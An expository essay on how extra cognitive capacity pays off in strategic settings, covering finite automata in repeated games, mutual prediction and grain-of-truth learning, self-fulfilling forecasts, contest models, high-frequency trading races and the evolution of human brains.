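Going from a million states to a billion raises the upper limit on the share of rounds Ben can win from about 58% to 60%. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that he can win almost every round when he has close to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and that there is no sudden jump at that point, since 1.999<sup>*n*</sup> states already bring him close to that success rate. The paper left open how well the best machines do with far fewer states.

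### States and bits

A memory of *b* bits has 2<sup>*b*</sup> states, so the number of bits Ben needs grows only in proportion to the length of Anna's cycle, even though the number of states grows exponentially. The numbers in the last column are therefore small. A phone can easily store Anna's 1,000 moves and win every round from the second repetition onwards.

Anna still needs less memory than Ben. Her machine has to store only its place in the cycle, which takes about 10 bits, because the list of moves is part of its design. Doubling the length of the cycle adds one bit to the memory she needs and a thousand bits to Ben's. Measured in bits, the limits on Ben's success show diminishing returns. The first 29 bits could raise his success rate by 10 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% takes at least another 388.

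The gap is wider if memory means the number of past rounds a player can recall. A rule that looks only at the last *n* moves can produce a sequence exponentially longer than *n* before it repeats, so a large computer might fail to store the cycle. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player with longer recall gains no lasting advantage unless that recall is exponentially longer.

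Ben can win with much less memory if he uses a better method or knows how Anna's machine is built. Ben-Porath's winning machine tests every machine Anna might be using, and there are about 10<sup>24</sup> with ten states. Makarov noticed that Ben only needs to know what Anna's machine does while it keeps losing, which leaves at most 20,480 possibilities. If Ben knows everything about her *n*-state machine except its starting state, *n*<sup>2</sup> states are enough. Against a 1,000-state machine, that is a million states instead of about 2<sup>1,000</sup>.

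An opponent with unlimited memory also needs time to learn. Neyman and Spencer report that such an opponent can win almost every round if the game lasts much longer than *n* log *n* rounds. They also report Neyman's conjecture that the opponent gains almost nothing if the game is much shorter. For *n* = 1,000 states, *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 10,000 rounds, though the theory doesn't specify the constant factor.

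All these results concern the memory needed to carry out a strategy. Ben-Porath leaves out the work of finding a strategy, and suggests imagining players of unlimited ability who must let limited devices play for them.

### Hiding behind randomness

If Anna's machine can toss a coin every round, it needs only one state, and no amount of computation helps Ben. Neyman calls the zero-sum theory trivial for such machines. The large memory requirements above therefore apply only when the weaker player cannot randomize during play.

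Instead of true randomness, a player can use a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose Anna uses a 100-bit seed and Ben knows the formula. Each round he watches rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after a little over 100 rounds he has enough data to identify hers. But there are about 10<sup>30</sup> seeds, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would let him search for a seed only 10 bits longer in the same time, and Anna can add 10 bits with almost no extra computation.

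Ben can break this defence only by finding a flaw in the formula or learning the seed. Tim Dierks's rock-paper-scissors program succeeded because ordinary random-number formulas are easy to work backwards. Cryptographers design generators to resist this, but nobody has proved that any of them is secure against every efficient method. Discovering a new method could therefore help Ben far more than a faster computer would.

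A sequence can work even if it is public, as long as the opponent's machine is too small to hold enough of it to use. Neyman proved that if Anna's machine is sufficiently larger than Ben's, some fixed cycle protects her against every machine of his size. If Ben's machine has ten states, then by the same kind of count as before, at least one cycle of 2,800 moves holds all 10<sup>24</sup> of his possible machines below 60% in every repetition.

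### Players who can't count the rounds

Extra memory never hurts a player in a zero-sum game, but in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Anna and Ben play 100 rounds. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in the last round whatever the other player does, and as in the centipede game, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Perfect reasoners therefore defect in every round and get 100 each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

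Now suppose that neither player's machine can have more than 99 states. Each player uses a two-state machine that cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. The other player could gain only by waiting until round 100 to defect, but counting to 100 takes 100 states. A machine with fewer states, facing constant cooperation, must either defect by round 99 or return to an earlier state and never defect. Defecting in round 99 gains 1 but then loses 2 in round 100, and defecting earlier is worse. Neither player can gain by switching machines, so both can cooperate throughout and get 300 each.

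One extra state would break this arrangement, but Neyman (1985) proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation can survive much looser limits. If a game lasts *T* rounds, the players can have *T*<sup>2</sup> states, or any other fixed power of *T*, and still come close to full cooperation in some equilibrium, provided *T* is large enough. Neyman's later survey adds that only one player needs this limit. Once both have exponentially many states in *T*, the only equilibrium payoffs are those of perfect reasoners, here 1 a round each. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mor and Rosenschein, likewise finds that a minimal limit on computing ability is enough to allow cooperation.

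These theorems show only that cooperation is possible. Players with little memory can also keep defecting against each other forever, and more capacity might help them start cooperating.

### The clever driver swerves

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can drive straight or swerve. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If both drive straight, they crash and lose 10 each.

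Suppose Anna always drives straight and Ben can predict her perfectly. Ben's best response is to swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10, so Anna gets 1 without thinking.

Ben's ability to predict Anna harms him by giving her a reason to drive straight every time. If neither driver can predict the other, they have an equilibrium in which each drives straight with probability 1/10 and loses 0.1 on average. Anna gains nothing by always driving straight against a Ben who plays this way, since she still loses 0.1 on average. If Ben can predict her, he swerves and she gains 1. Once she is set on driving straight, the ability does help Ben, because his equilibrium strategy would lose him 1.9 on average, 0.9 more than swerving.

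Stubborn drivers do badly when they meet each other. In a large population where predictors use the 1/10 mixture among themselves, a share *s* of stubborn drivers averages 1 − 11*s*, while predictors average −0.1 − 0.9*s*. These averages are equal when *s* is about 11%. Above that share, stubborn drivers lose more from crashes than they gain from drivers who swerve.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, found the same advantage in repeated games between a finite automaton and an opponent of unlimited ability. Their automata are connected, so the opponent can steer the machine from any state to any other. He can therefore experiment without doing permanent damage, learn how the machine works, and then play whatever earns him most against it. This strategy is dominant, meaning that it does at least as well as any other against every such machine.

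Whoever chooses the automaton can take advantage of that. In repeated chicken, the clever player will learn to swerve every time against a machine that always drives straight. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. It fails in a zero-sum game, where the clever player can drive any finite automaton down to the best payoff the automaton could guarantee by repeating a single move. In matching pennies, the automaton then loses nearly every round. The rivalry thesis assumes that greater capacity is an advantage in a contest, but here it helps the clever player in matching pennies and hurts them in chicken.

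### Harmful information

Information can hurt its owner in the same way. In games where moving first is an advantage, for example, the second player is worse off for seeing the first move (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014, *Value of information in noncooperative games*). Economists often trace the general point to *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990), which studies an informed outsider, the "maven", who can influence a game by choosing what to tell the players.

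In a simple card game, someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Anna guesses its colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets a payoff of 2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither has seen the card, Ben expects 2 from copying Anna and 3 from naming the other colour, so he disagrees and Anna also expects 3. Now suppose Anna sees the card and Ben knows she has. She would name the true colour and get 6 if he disagreed, so he copies her and each gets 2. Anna's information leaves both players 1 worse off, so both would pay an outsider who knew the colour not to reveal it.

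But if Anna sees the card and Ben has no idea that she has, he disagrees as before and she gets 6. She gains 3 from seeing the card, but would lose 4 if he knew she had seen it. If Ben puts the probability that she has seen it at *h*, he expects 3(1 − *h*) from disagreeing, which is more than the 2 he gets from copying her only while *h* is below one third. Above that he copies her, and Anna gets 2 even if she hasn't seen the card, so a reputation for knowing things can harm someone who knows no more than anyone else.

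Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, used this distinction to argue that the usual comparison is unsound because it compares equilibria of two different games. In one game Ben knows that Anna is informed, and in the other he knows that she isn't. If both possibilities belong to a single larger game, then a player who learns more, while everyone else's information stays the same, can't do worse in equilibrium. In the card game, when Ben isn't suspicious, Anna gets 6 if she is informed and 3 if she isn't. When he is suspicious, she gets 2 either way.

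The same argument applies to ability. Anna has two strategies, red and black, if she doesn't know the card's colour, and four if she does, because she can then choose a guess for each colour. More knowledge therefore always gives a player more strategies. Gossner (2010) proved a converse in *Ability and knowledge*, that whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the difference can be represented as those players having more information. Extra cognitive capacity that gives a player new strategies can thus harm that player in the same way as extra information, because people who know about it react to it.

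This problem doesn't arise in two kinds of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, extra strategies can't lower the payoff a player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows about them. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies another class, in which more information benefits everyone. Roughly, these are games where one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player. The problem can arise between these two cases, when the players' interests conflict only partly.

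### Committing, concealing and not looking

A clever player has the same options as a simple one, and can also decide when to be stubborn. Ben could lock his steering wheel before Anna locks hers. If she sees it in time and can still swerve, he gains 1. If she has already committed or isn't looking, they crash. A player therefore benefits from committing first, visibly, and in a way that is hard to undo. Simple players may find the last condition easier to meet, because everyone expects a clever player to reconsider when a crash is near.

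Concealment depends on what others suspect, not on moving first. In the card game, it works as long as Ben thinks the chance that Anna has seen the card is below one third. If they play repeatedly, she also has to use her knowledge sparingly, because an uninformed player would name the right colour only half the time. If she is right ten times out of ten, Ben should start copying her.

Ben can also refuse to look. If Anna knows that he can't find out whether she will swerve, driving straight no longer forces him to give way, and he can return to the mixture that loses 0.1 on average instead of 1. The fruit seller who ignored easily faked signals gained from similar restraint. But Ben must give up looking before Anna commits herself, and she must be sure that he won't look later. Once she is set on driving straight, he does better by looking, so a promise not to look does little to help him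 unless he makes it impossible to break.

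## Predicting agents who are predicting you

A driver who has locked the steering wheel is easy to predict, because the other driver's expectations can't change what she does. Prediction is harder when both sides can still react. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover that stops once on the way, and he knows that his enemy Moriarty has seen him leave. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at the earlier stop. If Moriarty foresees this, he will wait at the earlier stop, and Holmes should stay on to Dover. If Moriarty foresees that as well, Holmes should get off early.

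*Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) explains that Morgenstern used the example to argue that perfect foresight contradicts itself. Whenever one man makes a definite forecast that the other can work out, the other has a reason to prove it wrong.

Morgenstern returned to the chase in his 1944 book with von Neumann, where they treated it as a zero-sum game. Moriarty gets 100 points if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5 and Holmes with probability 2/5, so they end up in the same place 48% of the time. Each can correctly predict the other's probabilities, but not his actual choice.

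### Who can finish the calculation

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that people could be unpredictable even without random choices. He imagined someone whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. If she hears the prediction, she does something else. If she doesn't hear it, she can still do this if she has the predictor's data and enough computing power to repeat his calculation. In a milder example, a driver whose insurer refuses to cover him can infer that the insurer expects an accident, and may then drive more carefully.

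Anna is in the same position in matching pennies because she loses whenever Ben predicts her correctly. Scriven concluded that no predictor could succeed against such an opponent, however much he knew and however well he calculated.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes both players will finish their calculations. Ben's calculation has to cover everything Anna does before she chooses, including her attempt to repeat his calculation, and hers has to cover his in the same way. Suppose that following the other player's calculation to the end takes 1,000 steps more than the calculation itself. If Anna has a million steps, Ben needs 1,001,000, but then Anna needs 1,002,000. No pair of numbers is large enough for both of them, so Scriven can't assume that both will finish.

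If only Ben finishes, he predicts Anna correctly. If only Anna finishes, she knows that Ben can only guess. For any particular Anna there could be a Ben with enough computing power to predict her, and for any particular Ben there could be an Anna who escapes him. But Scriven needed a single Anna who could escape every possible Ben. Lewis and Richardson also considered an Anna who can calculate for as long as she needs. If Ben can do that too, neither ever stops, and Anna never makes the choice Ben was supposed to predict.

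The returns to capacity in this contest are very uneven. Extra steps don't help Ben until he has 1,000 more than Anna, and then he is certain to win. The lead he needs could also be much larger. If it takes ten steps to reproduce one step of the other player's calculation, each player needs ten times the other's computing power. When neither has that much, neither can finish reproducing the other's calculation. A shortcut that predicts Anna without reproducing her whole calculation would help Ben more than a slightly faster computer.

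Computing power stops helping Ben if he has to announce his prediction before Anna acts. Even a switch that always does the opposite of the signal it receives could make his prediction wrong. A bystander who hears Ben's announcement and keeps quiet can predict the switch every time. Ben fails because his own announcement helps determine what the switch does.

### A bound on errors when nothing predicts back

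Most of the physical world doesn't try to predict the people forecasting it. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff proved how well an ideal predictor would do in that case. The predictor treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. It gives each program a starting weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

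Suppose a *K*-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor's average includes that program, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence so far never falls below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. Whenever the predictor guesses the wrong symbol, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. The predictor can therefore make at most *K* mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program.

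The source of the data may also contain some randomness. Let *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> be the true probability that symbol *t* is a 1, given the earlier symbols, and let *M*<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the predictor gives it. Then

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>)²] ≤ (ln 2/2)*K* ≈ 0.35*K*,

where E is the average over all the sequences that the source could produce. The starting weight limits the total relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities to *K* bits, and each squared error uses up some of that allowance. For a 1,000-bit source, the squared errors add up to at most 347. The predictor can therefore be wrong by ten percentage points or more only about 35,000 times on average in an infinite sequence.

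No computer can carry out this method exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs, but the bound is still useful as an ideal case. The bound on total error doubles if the source takes twice as many bits to describe, but the errors still eventually become negligible. The bound also covers a source that reacts to the predictor's moves, as long as a program can describe the reaction, so it applies to opponents such as a tit-for-tat player, which is easy to learn.

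The guarantee fails when two such predictors face each other. Suppose Ben and Anna both use Solomonoff's method in matching pennies. Ben shows the side he expects from Anna, and she shows the opposite of what she expects from him. If a program could generate their moves, it would be among both players' hypotheses, so each would mispredict the other only a limited number of times. Ben would then win all but a limited number of rounds, and so would Anna, which is impossible. Therefore no program can generate their moves, and neither player is among the other's hypotheses. Without a finite *K*, the bound doesn't limit their prediction errors.

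For any program that makes predictions, a slightly longer program can run it and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so ordinary computers can't avoid the problem by using a simpler method.

### A grain of truth

The same reasoning about mistakes works for any list of hypotheses that includes the truth. If Anna's actual strategy is deterministic and Ben initially gives it a probability of one in a million, he will mispredict her at most 19 times, because a twentieth mistake would push the running probability below one in a million.

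In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this small initial probability a "grain of truth". In their model, players repeat one game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

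This is difficult because Anna's actual strategy is her best response to her own beliefs about Ben, so Ben's list has to include players who reason from lists like his. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on it cooperates until a certain round or the other player's first defection, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities Ben gives to these strategies, his best response is also on the list. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, his best response may be a strategy that isn't on it.

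Leike and colleagues note that this is typical, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about. Ben and Anna can't each be more powerful than the other.

### Two proofs that learning can fail

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows how easily players' beliefs can be wrong in a game like matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Ben, who wins if the coins match, begins by treating every bias as equally likely and sees Anna show heads in six of the first ten rounds. He now expects heads with probability 7/12, or about 58%, so his best response is to show heads for certain. Anna still thinks he is tossing a coin, so she believes he may well show tails when he is certain not to, and he makes the same kind of mistake about her.

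John Nachbar proved in 1997 that a broader list of hypotheses doesn't solve this. Whatever Ben believes, one of his best responses is a deterministic rule. Anna could work out what that rule will do next and show the other side. If Ben's list is broad enough to include this strategy, he should learn to predict it, but it beats him in every round, so he never does.

Nachbar's full proof also covers random strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that no set of strategies can combine in games like this one:

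- Players learn to predict any strategy in the set.
- The set includes simple variations of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy makes with some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Foster and Young proved a different result that holds whatever the players initially believe and however they learn. They add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, and each player knows only their own payoffs. A perfectly rational player will choose randomly between heads and tails only if she expects exactly the same payoff from each. If she cares only about the current round, the expected payoffs are equal at just one probability of the other player showing heads, such as 0.4837…, with infinitely many digits.

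After ten rounds, there are about a million possible histories, so she could be making at most a million different forecasts. The chance that one of them exactly equals a randomly drawn number with endless digits is zero. She therefore never tosses a coin, and neither does Ben. But if both choose a side for certain and both predict well, the loser will want to switch. Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about the future. They proved that for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

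This conclusion depends on players who always take the better option, however small its advantage. Real people probably shift towards the better option gradually as its advantage grows, so they wouldn't need an exact tie before mixing their choices. An outside observer may also see regularities that the players can't use. In matching pennies, if each player responds only to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, although neither player predicts the next round well.

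### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A program can predict another program by running it, but if the second program also runs the first, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces this simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query. Each query specifies a program and a number *p*. The oracle returns yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may return a random answer. The specified program can also query the oracle, even about itself.

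Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 either answer is allowed. Scriven's contrary person is predictable in the limited sense that the only consistent forecast is 50%.

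Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a set of strategies that includes everything a program with access to the oracle can do, and therefore every ordinary computable strategy. The set also includes best responses to beliefs that cover the entire set. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that a player with such beliefs has a grain of truth even when it faces players of equal power.

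The 2016 work did not give a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues gave one that also allows more than two actions. Players who start with these broad beliefs and care mostly about the current round eventually play matching pennies almost as if they were tossing fair coins, and they gain nothing from predicting each other correctly.

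This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs. The set lacks Nachbar's third property because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's random payoffs don't arise either, since programs can describe only a tiny fraction of all real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

Players who don't know the rules of the game may also be afraid to experiment. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ben repeats heads, heads, tails for ever while Anna always shows heads. Ben wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them, while Anna could win far more than a third. Neither changes, because each believes that doing anything else would probably mean getting nothing from then on. Thompson sampling avoids this. The player picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable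 ones, acts on it for a while and then picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

These results require an extreme amount of computation. No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Their program searches through tables of approximate answers and rejects inconsistent ones. At the tenth stage, each table contains answers to ten questions, given to the nearest 1/1,024, and there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible tables. The program doesn't have to try them all, but it may have to revise its early answers much later.

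All the players must also consult the same oracle. For the two drivers on the narrow road, keeping left and keeping right are equally consistent answers, and a shared oracle would pick one for both of them, partly serving the role that a convention has in real life. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

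### Forecasts that everyone can read

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as an election poll may. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the published number and stays within the range of numbers the forecaster could publish.

Suppose a forecaster predicts publicly that a vote share will be *p* per cent, and let *f*(*p*) be the percentage that results. Because *f*(*p*) can't be below 0 or above 100, *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* is 0 and at most zero when *p* is 100. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 100. A forecaster who publishes that *p*, a fixed point of *f*, will be right.

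Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a published forecast puts her above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses a quarter of a point for each point above 50. With a forecast of *p*, her result is *f*(*p*) = 60 − 0.25(*p* − 50). The forecast is correct when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 58. The last column shows a stronger reaction, in which she loses one and a half points for each point above 50.

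| Published forecast | Result, mild reaction | Result, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 54% | 59% | 54% |
| 58% | 58% | 48% |
| 60% | 57.5% | 45% |

The forecast of 60% was correct only while it stayed private. With the mild reaction, a forecaster could find the right number by trial and error, publishing 60, then 57.5, then 58.1, and so on towards 58. With the strong reaction, the same procedure gives 60, 45, 67.5 and 33.75, and the errors keep growing. In that case the forecaster needs a good model of how voters react, and extra cognitive capacity could be very valuable.

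No amount of capacity can produce a correct forecast if people's reactions make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose 100 people each want to visit a bar only if fewer than 60 people will be there, and they all believe the forecast. Any forecast below 60 brings everyone, and any forecast of 60 or more keeps everyone away. If they responded more gradually to the forecast, or chose at random with probabilities that changed smoothly with it, a correct forecast would exist. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same idea, finding a fixed point among probabilities.

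There can also be more than one correct forecast. If a forecast that 5% of a bank's customers will withdraw their money would lead 5% to do so, and a forecast of 90% would lead 90% to do so, either would come true if published. The forecaster can't choose between them by learning more about the customers, and the choice helps determine whether the bank survives.

### What extra capacity can change

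The limit on mutual prediction can disappear when only one side gains capacity. With enough extra computing power, Ben can finish his calculation and predict a deterministic Anna perfectly. If both sides improve equally, neither gets closer to finishing. A simulation in *Collective motion of predictive swarms* shows a similar pattern among agents competing for a resource. A few agents that looked ahead did better than the many that didn't, and they gained more by predicting better. When they competed against many other predictors, the more predictive agents consumed less of the resource.

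Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems fail because forecasters never know the starting state exactly, but Ben and Anna could know everything about each other and still be unable to finish their calculations. Chaotic systems are also predictable in the short term, so tomorrow's weather is fairly easy to predict, while mutual prediction can fail on the next coin.

A small improvement can also matter much more against another agent than in weather forecasting, but the other agent can undo its effect. If weather errors double every 1.5 days, cutting the starting error by 1% extends the forecast by about half an hour, whatever anyone else does. In the example with a million steps, a lead of 0.1% takes Ben from guessing to certainty, and Anna can make him guess again by adding a few thousand steps of her own or by tossing a coin. But most people stop after one or two levels of "I think that you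 think", so a capable predictor will often face someone who hasn't tried either.

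## Whether rivals who also improve keep the returns from falling

When Anna responds to Ben's extra computing steps by adding more of her own, Ben has a reason to add still more. The rivalry thesis relies on this kind of arms race. Rivals, unlike nature, adapt to the people who predict them, and the reward in a contest depends on being ahead, so extra capacity should always be useful.

McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, starts from the same contrast between nature and rivals but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. When one competitor becomes more skilled, the others can match the gain, so nobody benefits much. Natural challenges don't evolve in response, so people who learn to overcome them keep the benefit.

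McElreath counts what competitors gain after they have all improved, whereas the arms-race argument is about what one competitor would lose by failing to keep up.

### How capacity turns into wins

Suppose Anna and Ben compete for a prize worth *V*, and their capacities are *x* and *y*. In the simplest model, each unit of capacity works like a lottery ticket, so Anna wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). One more unit raises her expected winnings by about

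*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)².

When the two are equally strong, this is *V*/(4*x*). The marginal return therefore falls as both grow, even though Ben never stops improving.

Doubling, by contrast, has the same return whether Anna and Ben each start with one unit of capacity or a million. If Anna doubles hers, her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worth 16.7 when the prize is 100. If Ben then stands still, her second doubling adds 13.3 and her third 8.9, but if he catches up, her next doubling is worth 16.7 again. So the argument is right that a rival's progress restores the value of improving, as long as improvement is measured in percentage terms.

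In other contests, the outcome depends on the difference in strength. In a common formula, Anna wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*x*−*y*)</sup>). The table compares the two contests for a prize of 100, when Anna improves from an equal start and Ben doesn't respond.

| Units each player has | Ratio contest: one more unit | Ratio contest: doubling | Difference contest: one more unit | Difference contest: doubling |
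|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 50.0 |

In the difference contest, one more unit of capacity is worth the same however far both players have advanced. The two formulas are identical if strength in the ratio contest is *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, so they differ in how a unit of capacity changes a player's strength. Returns per unit hold up if each unit multiplies strength, and fall if each unit adds a fixed amount. Chess programs are closer to the ratio contest, since each tenfold increase in computing power came with about the same gain in rating.

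A contest may not be worth entering even if the marginal return never falls. Suppose each unit costs 10 in the difference contest, and both players have five. Anna has spent 50 to win an average of 50, so she makes no profit, but a sixth unit would raise her average winnings by 23.1 if Ben didn't match it. If he matches it, each loses 10 on average. At some point a player does better to give up, which the arms-race argument doesn't account for.

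The ratio contest has a stable equilibrium. If a unit of capacity costs *c*, each player buys until *V*/(4*x*) = *c*, and so spends *V*/4. When the price of capacity halves, both players buy twice as much, spend the same and still win half the time. With ten equal rivals instead of two, total spending rises from half the prize to 90% of it.

### Private and social returns

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971 why people may pay a great deal for information that does not benefit society as a whole. He distinguished foreknowledge of what will soon become evident anyway from the discovery of what would otherwise stay unknown.

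Suppose a trader learns a day early that frost will destroy much of the orange crop. She buys oranges at 100 a crate and sells them at 150 once the news is out. Her gain of 50 a crate is money the sellers would otherwise have made, and the trade produces no more oranges. A rival who pays to learn the news an hour sooner can take over her profit, but his spending produces no more oranges either. The forecast does save fruit if it reaches growers in time for them to light their heaters.

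The private return to prediction can therefore stay high while the social return is zero, or negative after counting the cost of the race. This gap depends on whether anyone can use the prediction to produce something, and it can arise in physical as well as social prediction, as it does for the trader in this example, who is predicting the weather.

### Faster traders, the same profits

Financial markets provide an unusually clear record of such a race. A futures contract and an exchange-traded fund can both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price is briefly out of date. The fastest trader can buy the fund, sell the futures contract and keep the difference.

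*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied these gaps using exchange data recorded to the millisecond. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the gaps stayed equally profitable. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react would have been in time for at least half of the gaps in 2005 but too late for at least half in 2011.

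Traders became much faster without using up the reward for being first, as the arms-race argument predicts for private returns. Society gained little, since hardly anyone benefits when two prices match 90 milliseconds sooner.

Ordinary market data record only the winner of a trading race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages from the London Stock Exchange that also record failed attempts to trade or cancel an order. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume.

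The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on every $10,000 traded. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so most traders weren't in the races.

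Budish and colleagues blame the market's rules. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so whoever reacts first can profit even from news that everyone sees at once. They propose collecting orders and filling them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster would then rarely gain anything, and firms would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design without these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. The returns to speed therefore depend on rules that exchanges can change.

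The markets show that a reward for being ahead can persist despite a great deal of progress, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. Reacting faster is only one part of cognitive capacity, and firms also bought an advantage in data. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes how they paid for early access to prices and put their computers next to the exchange's. The constant profits also don't show how much any one firm earned from its latest upgrade.

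### Why human brains grew

Human evolution is a much longer test. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over four million years. A human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest.

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) proposed that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with each other. He argued that natural selection should economise on any ability an animal doesn't need. Henry Ford supposedly did this with his cars, ordering cheaper kingpins after inspectors found that those in scrapped cars always had years of life left. Later writers developed Humphrey's proposal into the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, in which social competitors drive each other to become cleverer.

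Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, used a simulation to test whether such a race could work. Males use learned strategies to compete for mates, and a male's chance of beating a rival rises along an S-shaped curve as his total skill increases relative to the rival's. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold, and increasing either one lowers his chance of surviving.

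In the model, learning ability and the capacity to hold strategies barely grew for thousands of generations, because each is useless without the other and without somebody to learn from. Once both appeared together, they increased rapidly for 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The disadvantages of larger brains then stopped learning ability from growing further. The capacity to hold strategies kept growing until it approached the maximum the simulation allowed, so the model doesn't really show where that growth would end.

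The size of the prize for winning affected capacity less than one might expect. In one set of runs, Gavrilets and Vose gave a male who won every contest 5 mates instead of 20, and average capacity fell from 57 to 47.5, out of a possible 64. The strategies also became simpler over time because simple ones spread more easily, so competition between clever males didn't produce ever cleverer strategies.

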